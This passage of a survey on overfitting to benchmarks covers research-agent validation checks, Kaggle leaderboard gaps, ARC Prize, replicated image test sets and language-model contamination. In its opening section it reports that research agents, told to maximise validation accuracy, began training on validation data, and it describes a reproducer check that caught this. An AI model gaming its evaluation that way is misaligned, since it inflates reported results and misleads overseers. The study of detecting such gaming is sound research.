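4. The researchers score the new model on the validation set. The check fails if the explorer's score is better by more than 5% of the reproducer's score.

Suppose the explorer found that a certain architecture and learning rate work well. A short description can convey this, and the reproducer can use it. If the explorer instead memorised the labels of thousands of validation examples, a short description can't contain them. Even an instruction to train on the validation set would be useless, because the reproducer doesn't have that set.

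In the runs where agents saw only scores, the reproducer passed the check for 38 of 41 improvements, whether descriptions were 32 or 64 tokens long. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the description left out important details. Because language models already contain a lot of information about machine learning, the researchers also tried empty descriptions on six of the tasks. The reproducer then did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the descriptions were responsible for the later gains.

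Next, the researchers tried to make agents overfit. They let the explorer read every validation example and told it that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise validation accuracy. They also shrank the validation set for five of the tasks (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) and added wrong labels for two of those five. The agents soon began training on the validation data. In 38 of 102 saved versions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result in relative terms.

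With descriptions of 128 tokens, the check worked well:

| Saved versions | Check failed | Check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gap above 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Relative gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

The check therefore caught every large gap and raised false alarms for 6 of the other 64 versions. It needs no test set, so it could be useful to a team that can't afford one or wants to save the one it has. The main drawback is the extra work of running several more agents for each version and training at least one new model.

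However, this was an easy test, because training on the validation examples can produce a far larger gap than choosing among hundreds of models by their scores. If the explorer's model scores 94%, the check flags overfitting only when the reproducer's model scores below about 89.5%. It could easily miss the inflation of 1 or 2 points that repeated selection typically causes. The 102 versions also came from runs on only eight tasks, and versions from the same run tend to overfit in the same way, so the perfect detection rate of 38 out of 38 is less certain than it would be if the cases were independent.

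False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary projects, where large gaps are rarer. If 5 of 100 versions had overfit, the same error rates would give 5 correct alarms and about 9 false ones. A failed check is therefore a good reason to inspect the code and scores, but not enough to discard a model.

A description that is too short can cause a false alarm. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices. Reproducers given a 16-token description matched the explorer's performance, but those given 8 tokens did much worse because their description left out the batch size and two details of the architecture. A good approach that needs a long explanation could fail in the same way. A false alarm can also occur if the reproducer makes a mistake or has an unlucky training run.

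Some overfitting can pass the check because it fits into a short description. Recording which of 1,000 settings scored best takes ten bits, less than a single token can carry. That setting may owe part of its score to luck on the validation set, and a reproducer that uses it could build a similar model that benefits from some of the same luck. The mathematical guarantee allows for this.

Overfitting can also go unnoticed if the language model saw the validation examples during its own training, or if the reproducer downloads a pretrained model that may have seen them. The reproducer's score would then be inflated too, and the check would pass. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on ImageNet for this reason. They consider memorisation unlikely in their experiments because the explorers improved gradually and very short descriptions did worse, but they suggest testing this more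 directly with data collected after the language model was trained.

The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model. A match suggests that the explorer's model didn't overfit much, but doesn't prove it. If the two models are equally good, a team could use the reproducer's instead.

### Measuring how agents' gains carry over

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between validation and test results in *FML-bench*, a benchmark for research agents. They ran six agents three times on each of 18 tasks, for 324 runs of 100 steps each. All the agents used the same language model, code editor and scoring software, and saw only validation results. At the end of each run, the software scored the version with the best validation result once on the test set.

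The benchmark measures the gap as the difference between the agent's improvement on the validation set and its improvement on the test set, both relative to the starting code and rescaled to a common range. Without the rescaling, this would usually equal the change in the gap since the start. But the measure counts any result below the starting point as zero improvement and ignores the sign of the difference. Suppose both scores start at 70%, and the agent raises validation accuracy to 80% while test accuracy falls to 68%. The gap has grown by 12 points, but the measure gives 10 before rescaling. The software computes a test score only at the end of a run, so the benchmark can't show when the two scores diverged.

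The benchmark also compares agent designs, which creates a second opportunity for overfitting. Even if an agent never sees a test score, the people who design agents do, and they keep the designs that score best, so the test set works as a validation set for choosing designs.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, automated this second level of selection. Their system, AIDE², used one agent to rewrite another's code. Each rewritten agent worked on a set of tasks, seeing only public scores, and the system then graded its solutions on private data. It kept a rewrite only if the average private grade beat the previous best. Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

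The agent doing the tasks could not see these private scores, but they were used to choose which rewrites to keep. This selection probably inflated the final grade somewhat. The researchers recognised that they needed other data to show a real improvement, so they used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including FML-bench and MLE-bench. They tested the starting agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and one that their company's engineers had developed over two years.

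Both rewritten agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so a good deal of the improvement was real. The agent from step 85 also matched or beat the human-designed agent on each. But it did worse than the agent from step 47 on MLE-bench and on a weather-forecasting task, despite its higher private grade. Srikanth and colleagues say some such variation is expected when selection averages over very different tasks. Noise in the grades could have the same effect, and with only three runs per task on these two benchmarks, it is hard to tell the explanations apart.

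Noise matters more in this kind of search than in a single comparison because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, so one accepted by luck can misdirect all the later ones. To guard against lucky scores, the final agent had a rule that lowered a solution's score according to its distance from the median of the top solutions. When the researchers replayed this rule on the outside benchmarks, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice of solution, because it left the scores in the same order.

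## Competition records: public and private leaderboard scores

Kaggle, whose old competitions supplied the tasks for MLE-bench, also has a large record of how people overfit. Entrants see only their public scores until the deadline, but Kaggle also scores every submission on the private portion of the test set. Each submission therefore has its own gap between public and private scores, and a popular competition produces tens of thousands of these gaps.

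Entrants want to climb the public leaderboard, and many submit dozens of versions. But the prizes depend on the private scores, so entrants also have a good reason not to trust the public ones too much. Researchers who tune on a public benchmark and report the result are not scored again on hidden data, so they may take less care to avoid overfitting.

### Gaps in 120 competitions

Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They used private scores to approximate performance on the population, assuming that entrants hadn't adapted to the private portion. Entrants had its unlabelled inputs and could have adapted to them, but the researchers assumed this was rare or had little effect.

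For each of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the researchers plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of these competitions, the fitted line stayed close to the line where the two accuracies are equal, so gains on the public portion generally carried over to the private one.

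They then looked at the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, which should be the most adapted to the public data. The table gives the results for the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions.

| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Scores nearly equal |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public about 1 point higher |
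| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private about 1 point higher |
| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Scores nearly equal |

These gaps are far below the worst case. By the normal approximation, a boosting attack using 35,247 submissions would inflate the public score by about 8 points on a set of yes-or-no labels the size of the voting competition's public set. Real entrants worked in separate teams and were trying to build good models.

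Choosing the top 10% by public accuracy also favours lucky submissions, so a small positive gap would appear even without adaptive reuse. The standard error of a score on almost 60,000 examples is only about 0.2 points, so luck probably explains little of the Allstate gap, which may reflect real but mild overfitting. In the speech competition, a public score near 85% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a 1-point difference could easily be chance.

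### Separating noise from overfitting

To measure how much of each gap could be noise, Roelofs and colleagues compared it with what a random split would produce:

1. Take a submission and count its mistakes on the whole test set.
2. Imagine dividing the test set at random into portions of the same sizes as the real public and private ones.
3. Calculate how often the two accuracies would differ by at least as much as they actually did. This probability is the submission's p-value.

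If the submissions hadn't overfit, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers compared all submissions, the top 10%, and each team's first submission, which should be the least adapted. In the four largest competitions, the top 10% had the smallest p-values and the first submissions had the largest, as expected if the submissions had overfit. Only the voting competition had p-values close to evenly spread in all three groups.

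Even a small gap can have a small p-value. In the Allstate competition, where accuracy was around 55%, a gap of half a point would have a p-value of about 0.04, and a gap of 1 point would occur in only about one random split in 25,000. The calculation also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, but all entrants in a competition share one. If that split puts easier examples in the public portion, thousands of similar models will show the same gap. Thousands of submissions are therefore much weaker evidence than thousands of independent experiments. Kaggle's records give only total scores, so researchers can't make the paired comparisons that would remove some of this shared noise.

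The mean gap over all submissions in a competition was usually between −2 and +2 points, with about as many negative values as positive ones. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger positive gaps. Two were the contests mentioned earlier, one with brain recordings from seven people and the other with 90 public examples. Two others had only 209 and 100 private examples. In the fifth, on detecting surfaces with robots, the organisers confirmed that the public and private portions were not random samples from the same population.

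In these five competitions, the gap between public and private scores was smaller among the very best submissions. Overfitting should have made it largest there, so Roelofs and colleagues attribute the gaps to the data. Most competitions with large gaps were also classroom contests, which may get less quality control than competitions with prize money.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the study, objected to setting the brain-recording competition aside. The competition's organisers had split the data by person, which is realistic because a deployed system has to work on new people. Mixing each person's recordings across both portions would have inflated the scores. The objection is fair, and the study therefore provides little evidence about adaptive reuse when the test data come from new people, hospitals or time periods.

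For the other 86 competitions, which used measures such as AUROC and logarithmic loss, total scores aren't enough to calculate p-values. The plots looked similar, and the exceptions again had likely explanations in the data, such as non-random splits or a second stage with new test data.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples, counting the public and private portions together, but say that a reliable recommendation needs broader study. They also question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable. They can't determine this from their data, because Kaggle already limits reuse. Blum and Hardt note that it restricts how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, the precision of reported scores. Entrants also choose what to submit, and many test their models on their own validation data first. The record excludes the versions they discard,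 so the gaps describe a filtered set of models over a few months. We can't infer from them what happens when a research community works on one benchmark for a decade.

### Both scores over time

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) covers more of Kaggle's history and includes forecasting contests. It plots public and private scores over the course of many competitions. The two usually moved in parallel, although both varied a lot between submissions. They differed by about 5–10% on average, which Bönisch and Losaria take as a sign that most models generalise well.

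That percentage is the absolute difference between an entrant's two scores, divided by the range of public scores in the competition. If public accuracies ran from 40% to 90%, a discrepancy of 5–10% would be 2.5–5 accuracy points in either direction. One failed submission with 0% accuracy would stretch the range to 90 points and reduce the same discrepancy to 2.8–5.6%. Because the measure ignores sign, it also counts ordinary sampling noise as discrepancy, so it can't show how much entrants overfit.

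The exceptions are more informative. In the Optiver competition, entrants predicted closing prices for hundreds of stocks, and after the deadline the organisers scored the models on new market data as it arrived. Errors on the public leaderboard had fallen steadily towards zero during the competition, while private errors improved only slightly. In a brain-tumour competition with about 310 samples, the scores were hardly distinguishable from random guessing, and the two leaderboards diverged widely.

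In the M5 competition, entrants forecast Walmart's daily sales for one 28-day period for the public score and a later one for the private score. Many teams found that multiplying their forecasts by a number between 1.02 and 1.05 improved their public scores. They expected the multipliers to keep working because sales had risen in June in earlier years, but that pattern did not hold in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply on the private leaderboard, and some that had avoided the multipliers rose 1,000 to 5,000 places.

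The M5 teams had tuned the multiplier to the public scores, but it partly reflected a real feature of that month. More sales data from the same month would probably have confirmed it. Their losses therefore came from distribution shift as well as leaderboard tuning, and a larger public set would not have prevented them.

### When the public leader loses

Changes of rank are poor evidence of overfitting, although they get more attention than gaps. Suppose 200 teams have equally accurate models with independent errors. The public leader would finish around 100th on the private leaderboard on average, even if no team had adapted to the public leaderboard and the average gap was zero. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis for this reason.

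The 2014 Higgs boson challenge provides better evidence than ranks alone. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) describes how nearly 2,000 participants tried to separate simulated Higgs boson decays from background events. The score estimated how significant a discovery would be, roughly s/√b, where s and b are the expected numbers of signal and background events selected. Each team had to choose how strict its selection would be.

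Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The organisers plotted the team's score against the strictness of its selection and found a sharp peak in the public curve but not in the private one. The team had also said that it adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Together, the peak and the tuning are much stronger evidence of overfitting than a fall of seven places among closely matched teams.

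The winner, Gabor Melis, had a comparatively flat public curve. He credited his advantage to careful nested cross-validation, which means choosing settings on one part of the training data and scoring the result on another. Resampling the test data showed that his first place was secure, but second and third could have changed places. The public leader finished eighth, which was still a very good result, so tuning to the leaderboard had lost the prize but had not ruined the model.

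In the Photo Quality competition, however, Blum and Hardt found that the 50 submissions with the best private scores had slightly higher losses on the public data, which had given teams feedback, than on the private data. The public portion had 3,600 examples and the private portion 8,400. Two hundred teams made 1,830 submissions, of which Blum and Hardt could process 1,785.

Choosing those 50 by private score favours submissions that were lucky on the private portion, which could have produced some of this difference. The researchers also split the private examples in half at random 20 times and found that the difference was within one standard deviation of what random splits produce. On most splits, nearly all of the 50 submissions did better on the same half, because they made similar mistakes. A test on the private data could distinguish the public leader from only two of the next nine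 submissions, those ranked eighth and ninth, so most changes of rank near the top would mean very little.

MS MARCO, a set of search-engine benchmarks, had a much smaller private set. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, examined its leaderboard for ranking documents, which used 5,793 queries. Every entrant also had to run 45 private queries that didn't affect the public score. The researchers resampled each set of queries 1,000 times and recorded how the top public run ranked:

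| Queries and relevance labels | Measure | Rank of the top public run |
|---|---|---|
| 5,793 public, MS MARCO labels | MRR | First in 91.2% of trials, never below third |
| 45 private, MS MARCO labels | MRR | Fourth on average |
| 45 private, MS MARCO labels | NDCG@10 | Third on average |
| 45 private, TREC labels | MRR | Fifth on average |
| 45 private, TREC labels | NDCG@10 | Sixth on average |

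MRR depends on how high the first relevant document appears in the results, while NDCG@10 is calculated from the whole top ten. The TREC labels, from a yearly evaluation of search systems, cover many more documents per query.

The stable first place on the public queries doesn't rule out overfitting. Resampling reuses the same queries, so a run that had adapted to them would keep its advantage in almost every trial. But the private results are weak evidence too, because the standard error of a score on 45 queries is about 11 times the standard error on 5,793. Some competitors may also have trained on the previous year's TREC labels, which could explain the lower ranks with TREC labels.

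The leaderboard's rules allowed each group two submissions a month, and only one of them could involve very small changes. The institution with the top run had submitted only twice, compared with 12 times for the most active one, so it had little opportunity to overfit through its own scores. Craswell and colleagues note that it could still have benefited from other groups' feedback. Groups share code and ideas, and the ideas that spread are the ones that scored well on the same public queries, so counting one team's submissions doesn't measure this form of adaptive reuse.

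### ARC Prize: one hidden set for every score

ARC Prize is an annual competition based on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet first published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so entrants can't prepare for a particular rule.

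Through 2024, the ARC-AGI competitions lacked the usual protection of a separate final test. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that all four competitions used the same 100 private tasks for their running leaderboards, and that the 2024 competition also used them to decide the winners. The organisers estimated that participants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on these tasks. This may be an underestimate, as the 2024 competition alone had 17,789 entries.

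The organisers worried that each score could reveal a little about the hidden tasks. With only 100 tasks and 10,000 models chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee only that all the measured accuracies are within about 27 percentage points of their true values, with a 1% probability of failure. The guarantee is weaker still if entrants use earlier scores to choose later models. The feedback and the final result came from the same tasks, so nobody could calculate a gap to check whether the winning scores were inflated.

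A second leaderboard, for systems that used commercial models over the internet, did allow a comparison. Its organisers scored each system on 400 public tasks and 100 "semi-private" ones. The semi-private tasks were unpublished, but companies whose models had been tested on them could have kept copies. The organisers considered a result overfit if the two scores differed by more than 10 points.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Difference |
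|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

Only the system by Akyürek and colleagues exceeded the limit. The last four rows show commercial models given the same simple prompt, and they also scored 3 to 7 points higher on the public tasks. Nobody had tuned that prompt for each model, so the difference probably reflects easier public tasks, contamination or chance. Chollet and colleagues report signs that the sets differed in difficulty.

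The 10-point limit is also close to the noise level. For a system that solves about half the tasks, the difference between its scores on 400 and 100 tasks has a standard error of 5.6 points, so if the sets were equally hard, about 7% of such systems would exceed the limit by chance.

For 2025 the organisers replaced the puzzles with a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2. The main improvement was that scores seen during the competition no longer came from the tasks that decided the winners. ARC Prize's rules used a semi-private set for the standings during the competition and a different private set for the final scores. Each set had 120 tasks, only slightly more than before. Entrants also had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

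The competition drew 15,154 entries. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set, but NVIDIA, where the team's members worked, described 24.03% as a public-leaderboard score. The paper gives only private scores for the winners, so the gap between NVARC's public and private scores is unclear. With 120 tasks in each set, the gap would have had to be about 11 points to be distinguishable from noise.

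Private scores rose sharply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set and that the best, Fields Model, reached 91.25%. Luck on 120 tasks could not plausibly explain a rise of 67 points from 2025. However, if the organisers used the same private tasks in both years, the tasks were not completely untouched in 2026, because entrants had already seen their 2025 results on them.

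There is less evidence about the gap between public and private scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a public-leaderboard score of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, but subtracting another team's private score from it would not give a meaningful gap. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports both scores for one system outside the Kaggle competition, which solved 76.1% of 120 public tasks and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. The 3.2-point difference is well within sampling noise.

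*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found drops of 10–20% from public to private tasks, but only 13 of the 66 papers it surveyed reported both scores. Researchers may be less willing to publish a large drop, so the typical drop could be larger.

A small gap also doesn't show that ARC-AGI measures what its designers intended. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour names in its reasoning, although their prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. If the public and private tasks are very similar, such a model can do well on both.

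They call this a new form of overfitting, but it needn't involve distributional overfitting. A model that has learned to solve ARC-style puzzles in general may have high accuracy on the whole population of such puzzles. The concern is that after a system has practiced on one style of puzzle, its score is weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar problems, which the benchmark is meant to measure. New private tasks in the same style would not fix this.

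The designers therefore changed the format in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Systems have to explore interactive environments, most of which are private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. By design, the public environments lack some of the mechanics in the private ones. This makes it harder to prepare for the test, but a difference between public and private scores no longer indicates overfitting, because the two sets come from different populations. Only a difference between semi-private and fully private scores could still indicate overfitting, if those two sets are equally difficult.

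## New test sets for old benchmarks

Kaggle and ARC Prize set private examples aside before their competitions opened. Most research benchmarks have no private examples, and researchers have compared models on the same public test sets for years. To measure how much those scores differ from accuracy on new data, researchers have to collect a new test set and run the old models on it.

### Rebuilding a test set

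The method is to repeat the original recipe as closely as possible, with the same source of examples, labelling instructions and filters. Researchers then score published models on both sets and plot new accuracy against old. Recht and colleagues divide each model's drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is distributional overfitting to the old test set, and the distribution gap comes from any difference between the two populations. Sampling error comes from the new set's limited size and is at most about 1 point at the 95% level with 10,000 examples.

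Scores for a series of models help to separate these causes. In this invented example, four models appear in order of publication, and each of the last three columns assumes a single cause:

| Model | Old test set | New set, if its examples are harder | New set, if developers overfit the old one | New set, if C trained on the old test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
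| B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| C | 90% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| D | 93% | 88% | 88% | 93% |

If the new examples are harder, every model loses about the same amount, and D stays 13 points ahead of A. If developers overfit the old set, later models lose more because more tuning went into them. In that case, D's lead over A shrinks from 13 points to 8, and its lead over C shrinks from 3 points to 1. Contamination depends on what each model trained on, so it can affect C but not D.

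A uniform drop is still ambiguous. If reuse of the old set had inflated all four scores by 5 points, the new scores would match the column for harder examples.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of deep-learning models. A year later they added ImageNet and tested more models, including older methods that didn't use neural networks. This time accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

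The new sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew images from the same large collection as the original creators, and two graduate students did the labelling. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for images from a similar period and paid online workers to check them, as the original team had done. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
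|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

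The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test sets as on the old ones. On average, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If overfitting had grown over the years, these slopes should have been below 1, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation to the test set was an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy.

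The slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test set usually takes less from strong models, which could hide some overfitting.

A simple model from the same paper helps correct for this. It assigns every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and assumes that difficulty follows a normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a constant amount and vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every classifier should drop by the same amount on the probit scale. This scale converts accuracy to standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2.

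For the four CIFAR-10 models above, the drop on this scale is between 0.44 and 0.48. The same increase in difficulty therefore accounts for both the 12.5-point loss and the 2.9-point loss, and the newest model lost no more than expected. On ImageNet, the drop grows from about 0.32 for the two weakest models to 0.36 for the strongest. Either mild overfitting or a new test set whose images vary more in difficulty could cause this growth.

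### How noisy labels made the new ImageNet harder

Workers judged whether each candidate image for ImageNet showed the object it was meant to show. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who said yes, and it strongly affects accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set whose selection frequency averaged 0.73, 3.2 points lower at 0.85, and 2.1 points higher at 0.93.

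They used the first set for their main results because its selection frequency was closest to the 0.71 they measured for the original images. Puzzlingly, the new images appeared slightly easier for people but were much harder for the models.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to how the researchers had matched the images. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. If a Flickr candidate and an original ImageNet image both measure 0.75, the candidate's frequency is more likely to be too high, because theQ candidate came from a pool with many poor images while the original had passed a quality filter. This is the same selection optimism, but it affects the choice of images instead of models.

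They compare it to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If we flip every fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads each time, their records match those of the rigged coins. The coins we kept are still fair, but only new flips can show the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder for people too. The researchers then estimated what accuracy on the new set would have been if its true selection frequencies had matched the original ones. Using the newly collected frequencies directly reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. These frequencies still contain noise, and a statistical model that allowed for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

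The correction removed most of the drop, but it also weakened the evidence against overfitting. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). At the low end of that range, a 10-point gain on the old set would bring only a 9.2-point gain on the new one, so mild overfitting is possible. The remaining 3.6-point drop could partly reflect overfitting that affected all models equally, but also other differences between the sets. For example, the original images had to satisfy workers in both studies, while the new images had to satisfy workers only in the second.

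### The lost MNIST digits

A fresh random sample from the original population would avoid the matching problem. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, nearly had such a sample, because its creators made a test set of 60,000 digits but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 were lost, and Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the larger collection that MNIST came from.

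They also reconstructed the 10,000 released digits to check their method. A network called LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.82% on the official images and 0.81% on the reconstructed versions, so the reconstruction itself made almost no difference. The error rates on the missing digits were higher:

| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
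| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| Best model tested, an ensemble | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

After 25 years of experiments on the same 10,000 digits, test accuracy was inflated by less than half a percentage point. Of the models in this table, only VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped ranks, and their original accuracies differed by 0.04 points.

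Even these small increases may not all be overfitting. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which gives a digit the most common label among the k most similar training digits, has very little to tune. It still lost almost as much accuracy as LeNet-5, which suggests that the official digits were slightly easier. Nearly half of them came from just 48 writers, so they were not a perfectly random sample. But VGG-11's error rate rose by 43% in relative terms, compared with 8% for k-nearest neighbours, so the results don't rule out some adaptation by the modern networks.

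Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to the advantage of comparing models on the same examples. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 errors that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. The second is better with 95% confidence, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after 50 experiments, the margin of error around the first classifier's 2% error rate has grown to half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3-point difference between the two. A heavily reused test set can therefore still rank models reliably long after its absolute scores have become doubtful.

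Results on the image benchmarks fit the idea that similar models and simple, familiar designs limit test-set overfitting in ordinary research. Language models train on text from much of the internet, which can include the test questions, so training on those questions is another likely cause of lower accuracy on new ones.

### GSM1k and memorised problems

GSM8k is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new version called GSM1k, written entirely by people without help from language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the checks, and the researchers kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched those in GSM8k in size. They also asked for the same mix of short and long solutions as in GSM8k.

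They checked in several ways whether the new problems matched the old ones. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In another test, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets. The new problems therefore seem to be no harder than the old ones, and perhaps slightly easier.

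Accuracy fell by up to 8 points from GSM8k to GSM1k. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, as did many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. A consistent drop across a model family is more convincing than a drop in one model, because a model with 80% accuracy could easily drop 3 points by chance when each set has only about 1,200 problems.

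To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop more in accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The paper's abstract labels this figure r², but its analysis gives it as the correlation itself. If it is the correlation, differences in the assigned probability would account for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by drop.

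The exceptions also suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfit models, assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k test problems in their training data and assigned the text a high probability, but their accuracy hardly dropped on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which saved version of a model to release. Choosing a version this way is ordinary adaptive reuse, and we can't distinguish it from contamination by the drop on GSM1k.

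A small drop doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. If a model has memorised a share c of the old problems and could solve a share p of those anyway, memorisation raises its score by c(1 − p). With half the problems memorised, a model that could solve 60% of them unaided gains 20 points, while one that could solve 95% gains only 2.5. This may be why the strongest models showed so little inflation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a noticeable drop, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

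Later training can also weaken the effect of contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports experiments on MATH, a set of competition problems, with small language models of up to 344 million parameters. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, models reached a lower error than the researchers estimated clean training could achieve with any amount of computing power. Further training on fresh data reduced this advantage, so knowing that test problems were in the training data is not enough to predict how much they raised the score.

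By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8k, which left little room for their GSM1k scores to differ. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, marked *Math*, its leaderboard for the benchmark, as deprecated in January 2025.

### Later models on newer problems

Annual competitions provide new problems, so benchmark makers don't have to commission their own. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven sources, mostly competitions held in 2025. They ran models soon after each competition and flagged any released after it, since those might have trained on the problems.

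Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in most leading models' results on the 2024 edition of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. Their definition of contamination also covers tuning or choosing models by their benchmark scores, so this finding could include adaptive reuse. They found impressive results on harder competitions from 2025 too, so memorisation can't explain all of the models' success.

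Scores from different years are hard to compare, however, because each AIME has only 30 problems. For a model that is 85% accurate, the difference between two years has a standard error of up to about 9 points. Balunovic and colleagues generated four answers per problem and treated all 120 as independent when they calculated the margins of error, so the true margins are wider. Testing more models doesn't make the years easier to compare, because every model is tested on the same 30 problems, and one year's exam may be harder than another's.

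*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 2026 models' scores on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with their scores on modified versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

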